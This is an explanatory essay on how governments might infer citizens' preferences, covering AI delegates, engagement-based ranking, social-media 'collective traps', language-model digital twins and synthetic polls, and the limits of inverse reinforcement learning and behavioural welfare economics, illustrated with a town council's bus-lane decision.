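The instructions seem to have been weak because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a description of each participant's preferences from the 13 choices, an agent using that description reached 73%. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long. The gap was wider for people whose choices departed from standard theory. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so a person who maximises expected utility would not switch. Participants who never showed patterns like this communicated about equally well either way. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others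 have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of their two agents to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance. A government that let citizens choose how to communicate with their AI delegates would respect their autonomy, but it couldn't count on them to choose the method that represented them best.

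The experiment's main limit is that it scores agents against participants' later choices, which favours the agent that learned from earlier choices. Suppose a participant gambles more than she thinks wise and writes "avoid big risks". If she goes on gambling, the agent that follows her instructions scores badly, even though it may be doing what she would want on reflection. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and actions conflict. Their results are good evidence about how to predict choices between lotteries, but weaker evidence about how to find out what people want from a government.

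An agent with both kinds of information also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results. But when the choices and the instructions pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two governments with the same records of a citizen could therefore reach different conclusions about her simply because they used different models.

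### When people keep clicking

Social media companies already run revealed-preference systems on a huge scale. A platform that ranks posts by how likely a user is to reply, share or linger treats those actions as signs of what she wants to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this against what users said in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including whether she wanted to see more like it.

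Across all posts, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also chose posts that were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and reading them made users feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, which a preference model built on engagement would count as satisfaction.

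The audit suggests that engagement is least reliable as evidence in politics, where a government would most want to use it. It doesn't show that engagement is useless, because both effects on users' ratings are small and the first favours the algorithm. The participants were online survey workers, who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Following stated preferences also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by what she said she wanted, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and posts that attacked her own. Attacks on her opponents stayed at about the same level. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided much of this, but it added a goal the users hadn't asked for.

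### Products people wish did not exist

A person can also choose sensibly and still dislike the situation that makes the choice sensible. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). Their policy brief on the experiment, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes a sample of more than 1,000.

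Students first stated the payment they would need to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less, so a student who exaggerated could miss a deal she wanted. TikTok users asked for $55 on average. By the usual economic measure, the app was making them better off.

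Students then considered a different offer, in which all the participants at their university, including them, would leave the app together. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this, and Instagram users would pay $6. Non-users would pay too, which is hard to explain unless other people's use was making them worse off. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without an app why they stayed on it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The students weren't simply hostile to apps, since only 5% of respondents preferred a world without Maps, which has no social side.

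In the experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence at their university, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Four weeks without TikTok on campus is a much smaller change than a world without TikTok, which may explain part of the gap. College students may also be unusually sensitive to what their friends do. Even so, the main result is a serious problem for anyone who infers support for a product or policy from how many people use it.

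Individual behaviour can also mislead a government about the effects of a ban. A follow-up, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), compared one person leaving TikTok with a ban that removed everyone at once. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, presumably because their friends would be moving there too. A regulator who studied only people who quit on their own would underestimate how much those apps would gain from a ban.

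### Consumers and citizens

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people have two kinds of preferences. As consumers they pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens they judge what their community should do. He noted that he loved his car and hated the bus, yet voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport. He also told his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have liked to ski there, and few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild. Nearly all of them thought building the resort would be wrong, but a planner who inferred their preferences from their holiday choices would have approved it.

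The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). People who mostly watch light entertainment may vote to support serious broadcasting. Sunstein suggested that they may be voting for what they aspire to, guarding against their own temptations, or thinking of others. He held that a democracy may act on such considered judgements even when they conflict with what the same people buy.

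Economists reply that nobody needs two sets of preferences to behave like this, because the shop and the ballot offer different choices. Suppose a resident cares only about how many minutes her journey takes:

| | Everyone else drives | Everyone else takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| She drives | 30 | 15 |
| She takes the bus | 40 | 20 |

A commuter arrives sooner by car whatever the others do, so she drives. If everyone reasons like this, the trip takes them all 30 minutes. She will then vote for a measure that moves everyone onto the bus, because it cuts her trip to 20 minutes. Her driving and her vote both come from wanting a shorter trip. This explanation fits the students in the TikTok experiment well. They would pay for everyone to leave the platform but would demand payment to leave on their own, and they stated both preferences in dollars.

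Economists can also question whether votes are better evidence than purchases. If a petrol tax would cost the resident $500 and her vote has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting for the tax costs her an expected five cents. She can therefore vote for whatever makes her feel virtuous at almost no cost, whereas she bears the full cost of any petrol she buys.

The reply works less well for Mineral King. An economist can say that the students valued the wild valley more than the skiing, and try to measure that value by contingent valuation. Sagoff answered that this mistakes a judgement for a desire. The students were claiming that the resort was wrong, and we assess a claim by examining the reasons for it, not by asking what its supporters would pay.

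The council could try to find out why a resident supports the bus lane by offering her free parking for life if she drops her support. A generous enough offer should persuade her if she wants the lane for her own convenience, but it will probably insult her if she thinks the town owes a decent service to people who can't drive.

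## Predicting citizens' views with language models

A language model could fill some of the gaps that surveys and ticket machines leave by predicting what each resident would say about the bus lane. One way is to build a digital twin, a language model given data about one person to predict that person's answers or votes.

### How to build a digital twin

To build and test a twin of one resident, the council would go through four steps:

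1. Collect data about her. These could be just her age, sex and education, or the transcript of a long interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a twin as a language model combined with rich information about a particular person, which would exclude the thinnest versions.
2. Give the data to a language model. The simplest method is to put them in the prompt, the text the model responds to, with an instruction to answer as she would. The council could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on residents' past answers so that its internal settings change.
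3. Ask the model about a proposal that the data don't cover, such as the bus lane.
4. Ask the resident the same question and compare the two answers.

Researchers often test a model's predictions against answers they have already collected but kept hidden from the model. They also need a baseline for comparison, because if 75% of residents like a proposal, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 75% of the time without using any information about them.

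### An early test in Brazil

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested this approach on choices between real policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website called Brazucracia picked the proposal they preferred from each pair they saw. A volunteer might choose between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right.

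The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a participant (say, a 26-year-old liberal man in Rio de Janeiro with a master's degree), a pair of proposals and his choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from their personal details alone. This was a test of thin twins, because the models had seen no earlier choices by these people.

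The most accurate model, Llama 2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and three others got 69% or 70%. Guessing would get 50%. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives the accuracy as around 70 to 77%.

The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate who shares their politics. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. Overall, the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule can't predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models got 65% to 77% of those right.

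So the models had learned something beyond party loyalty, though part of what they learned may have been which proposals almost everyone likes. Leaving out details such as education barely affected how well they reproduced the group's overall ranking of the proposals.

That ranking used each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. A random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, gave a poor estimate of the whole group's win rates, with an $R^2$ of about 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised the $R^2$ to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Such a model would therefore help a council most when the council has surveyed very few people.

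All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Three were also more accurate for younger people. More liberals than conservatives had taken part, but the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the imbalance doesn't explain the gap. The models' predictions could also change when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. In some cases, the models predicted the same proposal in both orders less than 70% of the time.

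This early work used small models from 2023 and 2024 and volunteers who aren't representative of Brazil's population. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for full use in a democracy. In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero argues that we should ask for whom a twin is accurate and under which political conditions. Gudiño-Rosero also proposes that citizens control the models, code and data behind their own twins. If that proves too hard to govern safely, developers could instead build twins of elected representatives from public records.

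### What "85% accurate" means

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave their models far more information about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life and views on society. The researchers put each full transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

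The best-known result is that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin matches the person's answer}}{\text{person repeats her own answer}} = \frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85$$

The twins therefore got about 31 answers in 100 wrong, not 15. The 85% figure can easily be mistaken for the share of answers they got right. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, a commentary by Pereira and Xing, two policy researchers in Singapore, said that the profiles could simulate survey responses with "85 per cent accuracy".

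It makes sense to allow for people's inconsistency when judging a digital twin, but the 81% rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't the highest accuracy a twin can reach. If a resident says yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of her answers will match 82% of the time, while a twin that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same relative scale, so the interview added 14 points. Twins given a random fifth of the transcript still scored 79%, so a fifth of the interview was enough for more than half of that gain.

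Park and colleagues' revised paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Interviews alone gave a raw accuracy of 69%, about the same as before, and adding each person's answers to other surveys raised it by about three points. The researchers also compared each twin's answers with those of its own person and those of a simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins built from demographic details agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 75% of the time. For twins built from interviews and surveys, the figures were 73% and 64%.

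The extra information didn't help the twins predict behaviour. Participants also played games in which they divided or risked real money, and none of the prompted twins predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice. A twin that accurately predicts a resident's survey answers may still predict her behaviour poorly.

### How a 54% majority disappears

Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent a population. Say 54% of the town's residents support the bus lane, and the council has a twin of every resident that is right about 75% of the time. The result depends on which residents the twins get wrong:

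| Out of 100 residents | Actual number | Predicted to support, if twins are right about 75% of each side | Predicted to support, if twins are right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 54 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
| Opponents | 46 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 47 |

If the twins misclassify supporters and opponents at the same rate, they shrink the majority but don't reverse it. A proposal with 90% support would appear to have 70%. If they misclassify supporters more often, as in the last column, the bus lane loses. Those twins are still right about 74.6% of the residents, so a council that knows only the overall accuracy can't tell whether the errors have reversed the result.

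In general, if $s$ is the true share of supporters, $a$ is the twins' accuracy for supporters and $b$ is their accuracy for opponents, the predicted share is

$$p = a\,s + (1-b)(1-s)$$

A council that knew $a$ and $b$ could work backwards from 47% to 54%. It would have to ask real residents to learn these values, which might be different for the next proposal. For example, graduates might make up most of the bus lane's supporters but not most of a new car park's.

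Adding more twins doesn't solve the problem, because these errors don't cancel out. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated people in a poll from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Pollsters can also combine real and simulated answers. In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, says this can increase a survey's effective size without, in theory, making it less accurate. If the council in the example asks 400 randomly chosen residents and has a twin of everyone, with the error rates in the last column, the best combination of the two is about as precise as asking 530 people. The council would save about 130 interviews but would still need the other 400.

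### Simulated polls against real ones

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins against three of its own surveys. It created one twin for each real respondent to compare the two groups question by question (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). For the January survey, it simulated the same 6,700 people with two models. Pew's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 11.4 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 with GPT-5.1. An error of that size could make a 54% majority look like a minority.

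The two models also disagreed with each other, as these percentages show:

| Statement | Real adults | Claude twins | GPT twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| Their side has been losing more often than winning | 63 | 63 | 100 |

A government that used GPT-5.1 would have found no satisfied citizens. On other questions, the Claude twins were nearly unanimous where real adults were divided. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of them gave the answer that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the share of real adults who did. About a quarter of real adults said that both countries gain equally.

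The errors also differed by party. The twins put Donald Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April, while the real figure was 37% and then 34%. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) shows that the twins were within three points for Democrats but overstated his approval among Republicans by 16 points in January and 19 in April. Their answers did not reflect Republicans' declining enthusiasm for him. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the twins were also especially error-prone for Black adults.

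In experiments by Morris and colleagues, a different simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer, but Pew's results support the same conclusion. Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* describes research by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, which found that small choices in how to set up a simulation can also change its results dramatically. Few poll questions are less familiar than a bus lane on one town's main street, so the council should expect errors towards the larger end of the range Morris and colleagues found.

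### Years of life and hard work

Models may do better at predicting preferences that don't change with the news. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, studied how people trade income against a longer life or easier work. The researchers showed people pairs of complete life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves, rather than inferring these trade-offs from wages in dangerous jobs. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. They analyzed nearly 30,000 choices by 2,907 Americans.

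GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. The researchers ran it before they published the human results, so it couldn't have copied them. They estimate that it identified the life most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. For extra years of life and for hardship at work, its dollar valuations were within 50% of those the researchers derived from people's choices. That is a wide margin, but estimates from the wage studies behind the official American value of a statistical life differed from each other by more.

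Abdel Haq and colleagues also found that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without knowing anything about individuals. If 70% of people prefer one life, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with 70% of people. The researchers say they can't establish that the model predicts the preferences of specific individuals. Their method could help a government estimate an average trade-off across a population, but the council couldn't use it to identify which residents would give up income for a shorter working day.

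### Simulated opinion as news

In March 2026 the American news site Axios published an article on maternal health citing a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. Aaru, a start-up that simulates survey respondents, had produced the finding without asking any people. Axios later added an editor's note identifying Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

The figure may well have been right, but readers could not tell what kind of evidence it was. In an essay reprinted in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht argue that polls are valuable only insofar as they summarise what actual people think. They concede that ordinary polls rely on models too. When the journalist Nate Cohn gave five pollsters the same raw data in 2016, their results differed by up to five points, but the pollsters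 were all adjusting answers that people had given.

Political campaigns already use simulated voters, though there is less evidence that governments do. Key cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff to the British prime minister, was experimenting with simulated voters. But Jon Nash, whose company builds such tools, told her there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, because it lacks credibility.

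*Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his team, proposes rules for when political parties may use simulated focus groups. Novelli explained the rules in an interview with Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Under these rules, a party shouldn't use simulations to learn how people make sense of politics. It may use them to test a message or position, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do, whether the party could reverse the decision, and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. For example, a party may use them for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to join an alliance.

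By these rules, the council could try out a leaflet about the bus lane on simulated residents, but it should ask real ones before it digs up the parking spaces. Even for the leaflet, the simulated residents would exaggerate how many people it would persuade. In five social science experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with their most detailed twins, the typical effect was about five times as large as among people. The twins were much better at predicting which experiments had larger effects, so they might still help the council choose between two leaflets.

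Novelli also warns that language models imitate average people well but unusual people badly, even though unusual people often change what others think. The bus driver who knows that the buses can't make the turn by the church is an example. Her digital twin could reproduce her objection only if she had already told someone about it.

### Answers and wishes

Even a perfect twin would predict only the answer a person would give. Researchers score twins by how often they match what people said, and people answer some questions in a hurry or without knowing the facts. If a resident opposes the bus lane because she wrongly believes the bus will come only twice an hour, an accurate twin will predict that she opposes it. Researchers would mark a twin wrong if it predicted her informed answer instead. Perfect twins would also reproduce framing effects, so the council would still have to decide how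 to word the question.

Some researchers tell an AI system to judge what is in a voter's interests instead of predicting her views. Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether a council may count it as the vote of someone who stayed at home, or whether the result may bind her.

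## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A resident drives to work every day. If she loves her car, the council should probably leave her alone. If she wants the quickest trip and wrongly believes that the bus is usually late, a leaflet might be enough to change how she travels. The council sees only her behavior, which depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it.

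### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot work for people who make mistakes without added assumptions that cannot be derived from any observation.

They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function $R$, a kind of utility function, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner $p$ turns that reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what she does in every situation. The planner contains her false beliefs, habits and lapses of attention as well as her good reasoning. A planner and a reward function together are a possible explanation of her behaviour if

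$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she never meets, so watching her for longer would add no information.

The paper's first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. An observer could therefore claim that the resident's only goal is to swim to work and that her planner makes her drive instead, and nothing she does could refute the claim.

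Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three "degenerate" explanations, which fit her behaviour perfectly but tell us nothing useful about her:

| Explanation | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | She would drive whatever her goals were |
| Perfect maximiser, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | 1 | 0 | She picks the highest reward |
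| Perfect minimiser, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | −1 | 0 | She picks the lowest reward |

They all predict that she drives every day, but they have different implications for the council. If she has no goals, nothing the council does matters to her. If she is a perfect maximiser, the council should make sure she can keep driving exactly as she does now. If she is a perfect minimiser, the council would help her by taking away her car.

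A more believable explanation also fits. In the earlier example, a punctual bus was worth 3 to her, a late one −2, and driving 1. If she thinks the bus is late half the time, she expects only 0.5 from it, so she drives. The bus is actually late 20% of the time, which makes its expected value 2, so driving is a mistake. But she would also drive if every value had the opposite sign and she always picked whatever looked worst to her, because she would expect −0.5 from the bus and −1 from driving.

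### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor is the rule that, among theories that fit the evidence, we should prefer the simplest. It usually rules out theories as contrived as the perfect minimiser. To test whether it would do so here, Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

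Degenerate explanations of the resident's behaviour are among the simplest that exist. A program can recover her behaviour from any explanation by running the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Degenerate explanations are barely longer than that description. For example, a program can write out the perfect maximiser using the list of what she does, a line that gives 1 to everything on the list and 0 to everything else, and a line that picks the highest number.

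An explanation of her behavior also stays almost as simple when it is reversed. Adding two minus signs to a program that contains her real planner and her real goals turns them into a planner that seeks the worst outcome and goals that are the opposite of hers. Both versions predict the same behavior, so someone who judges by simplicity alone can't tell what she wants from what she most wants to avoid.

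Armstrong and Mindermann also think that any sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation, but the problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

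The results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three explanations in the table but should still allow others that combine them.

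The same behavior can fit opposite goals in cases less far-fetched than a commuter who seeks misery. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect his hand to be better because he seems confident. Someone who could see how she reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but would first have to know what the processes in her brain mean.

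### How bad a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about what ignorance of someone's goals could cost. Regret is the difference between the best result a person could have had, judged by her own reward function, and the result she gets. If an AI system follows the policy $\pi_a$ on her behalf, then

$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi_a, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

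In words, whatever the system does, she could have goals for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose the council must choose between the bus lane and the parking, and knows nothing about what a resident wants. Her reward for each lies between −1 and 1. If the council builds the lane, she may value the lane at −1 and the parking at 1, which gives the largest possible regret, 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is at most 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

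The bound describes the worst case among all possible goals, including absurd ones such as wanting every bus to break down. A council that could rule out a few absurd goals might do much better, so the bound doesn't show that a council would usually do this badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing assumptions about people's goals or planners, which nobody can deduce from observation. Examples are that people rarely aim for the worst outcome and that someone who misread the timetable has made a mistake. The noisy-choice formula includes another, that errors are random and people are more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Philosophical tests of whether a want is a person's own could supply some of these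 premises. A government that infers preferences from behaviour has already adopted others, even if no official wrote them down.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. The agreement doesn't refute their theorem, but it makes the theorem less alarming, because a designer can build in the assumptions that nearly everyone shares, such as that a commuter isn't a perfect minimiser who always does what they least want.

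People disagree in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would say that a resident who misreads the timetable is making a mistake, but they would probably disagree about one who knows the timetable and drives because she can't bear to stand next to strangers.

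A designer could also measure people's errors on tasks with a known goal and correct for them elsewhere. The council might offer a resident $10 if she can say how often the bus is late. If she wrongly answers "half the time", the council has some evidence that the same error affects her commute. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried learning people's errors and goals in separate steps in 2019 and concluded that the approach had significant practical challenges. The approach also assumes that the goal of the task is known and that people make the same errors elsewhere. The resident almost certainly wanted the $10, but she may be more careful in a paid test than on her morning commute.

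The council could ask her why she drives. To an observer who assumes nothing, her answer is just another action, and a planner that makes her drive against her wishes could also make her say she enjoys it. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the noisy-choice formula to language by treating a sentence as a choice among the things a person might have said. Speech becomes much more useful once the observer assumes that people usually try to tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. If she says she drives because the bus is late half the time, the council can check that belief against the bus company's records.

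This seems to be the best of these replies, since it can replace a question about what she wants with one about the bus. It works less well when she describes her values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The council would then need a reason to believe one account over another.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

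People's behaviour can leave their goals uncertain even when they make no mistakes. Several reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an observer can narrow them down but can't pick one. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability. They proved that under the standard models of choice, including perfect rationality and noisy choice, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the AI system uses the inferred reward function in the same environment it learned it from. They found no such guarantee for new environments.

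For example, Ana drives because the car takes 20 minutes and the bus takes 40. Ben drives because he likes to be alone. While the bus is slow, the council can explain both choices with the same reward function. If a bus lane cuts the bus journey to 15 minutes, Ana will switch and Ben won't, but the council can't tell this from their current choices. This is a serious limitation for governments, because most policies are meant to change the environment. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues (2021) showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the buses already run faster in the school holidays, the council can look at who takes them then.

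Skalse and Abate think the model of how people choose will also be wrong to some extent, because no realistic model can capture everything that connects people's preferences to their behaviour. They found that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error. But even a mild error about how much a person discounts the future, or about how her actions lead to outcomes, can make the inferred rewards very wrong.

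A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a resident would pay at most $1,000 for a parking space that she can use forever. Each year's use is worth $r$ to her, and she multiplies the value of anything a year away by a discount factor $\gamma$. Then

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} = \$1{,}000$$

The space is worth $10 a year to her if the modeller assumes that $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $50 if the modeller assumes 0.95. Suppose the bus lane would take away her space but give her better buses worth $30 a year. Whether the lane appears to help or harm her then depends on a small difference in how patient the modeller assumes she is.

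A modeller can also be wrong about which options people had. If the last bus leaves before a nurse's shift ends, her driving is not evidence that she dislikes buses. Freedman and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate discuss, showed that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that errors in the inferred rewards shrank as the model of choice became more accurate, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it is never quite right.

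### Keeping the choices that never reverse

Economists faced the same problem when psychologists showed that people's choices can depend on apparently irrelevant details. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposed a way to judge whether a policy makes someone better off without reconstructing her hidden goals.

They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, features of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that the government treats as irrelevant to its evaluation. Examples include the time at which she chooses, the order of a list, and the default, which is what she gets if she does nothing. Write $X$ for the set of options, $d$ for the ancillary conditions, and $C(X,d)$ for the options she is willing to choose. Bernheim and Rangel rank $x$ above $y$ only if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

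$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available}$$

They proved that this ranking never forms a cycle, so a government can't follow a series of supposed improvements back to where it started. They also proved that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

The price of this caution is that the ranking may be empty. Suppose the council offers each household either a free bus pass or a free parking permit, and sends out a form with one box already ticked. One resident always leaves the form as it is:

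| Options | Box already ticked | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or permit | Pass | Pass |
| Pass or permit | Permit | Permit |

She has taken each option when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, both are the best she can do. But the council still has to send her a form, and she will get whichever option it has ticked. If the form also offered $5 in cash and she never took it, the council could at least rank the cash below the pass and the permit.

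*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the main disagreement among economists to two principles: that whatever a person chooses is best for her, and that what is best for her can't depend on something like a ticked box. The principles conflict on this form, so nobody can consistently apply both to this resident.

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for building a model of how people choose. For instance, the council might assume that some residents read the form and pick what they prefer, while the rest keep whatever is ticked. Suppose it sends each version to a random half of the town, and 80% of residents get the pass when the pass is ticked, but only 30% do when the permit is ticked. Under this model, the 50-point difference is the share of residents who don't read the form, so the other 50% do read it. The 30% who get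 the pass when the permit is ticked must all be readers, which means 60% of readers prefer the pass. The council could then make the pass the default, but only if it also assumes that non-readers want the same things as readers.

Bernheim and Rangel's approach also requires judgements about what counts as an ancillary condition. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if the government chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option, while the time at which the person chooses is an ancillary condition because it would not.

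Bernheim and Rangel also let a government disregard some choices, such as those a person makes when the situation confuses or manipulates her. Dropping these choices can produce a ranking of her options where there was none, but people may disagree about which to drop. Suppose a resident plans every evening to take the bus and drives every morning. Some would disregard the morning choice as a failure of self-control, while others would disregard the evening plan because she can't fully appreciate the comfort of a warm car while she is at home. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices alone can't settle this, which is very close to what Armstrong and Mindermann concluded. Respect for choices is itself a normative assumption, and if the resident always chose what she wanted least, a government that respected her choices would do the same.

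### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists want to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why it would have a consistent preference between every pair of options.

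"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. It then imagines him with the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a computer's memory, but with the same feelings. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet these reasons may still not settle which is better. If they don't, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error in reasoning. In that case, an economist who removed all of Joe's mistakes would find no hidden preference for either one.

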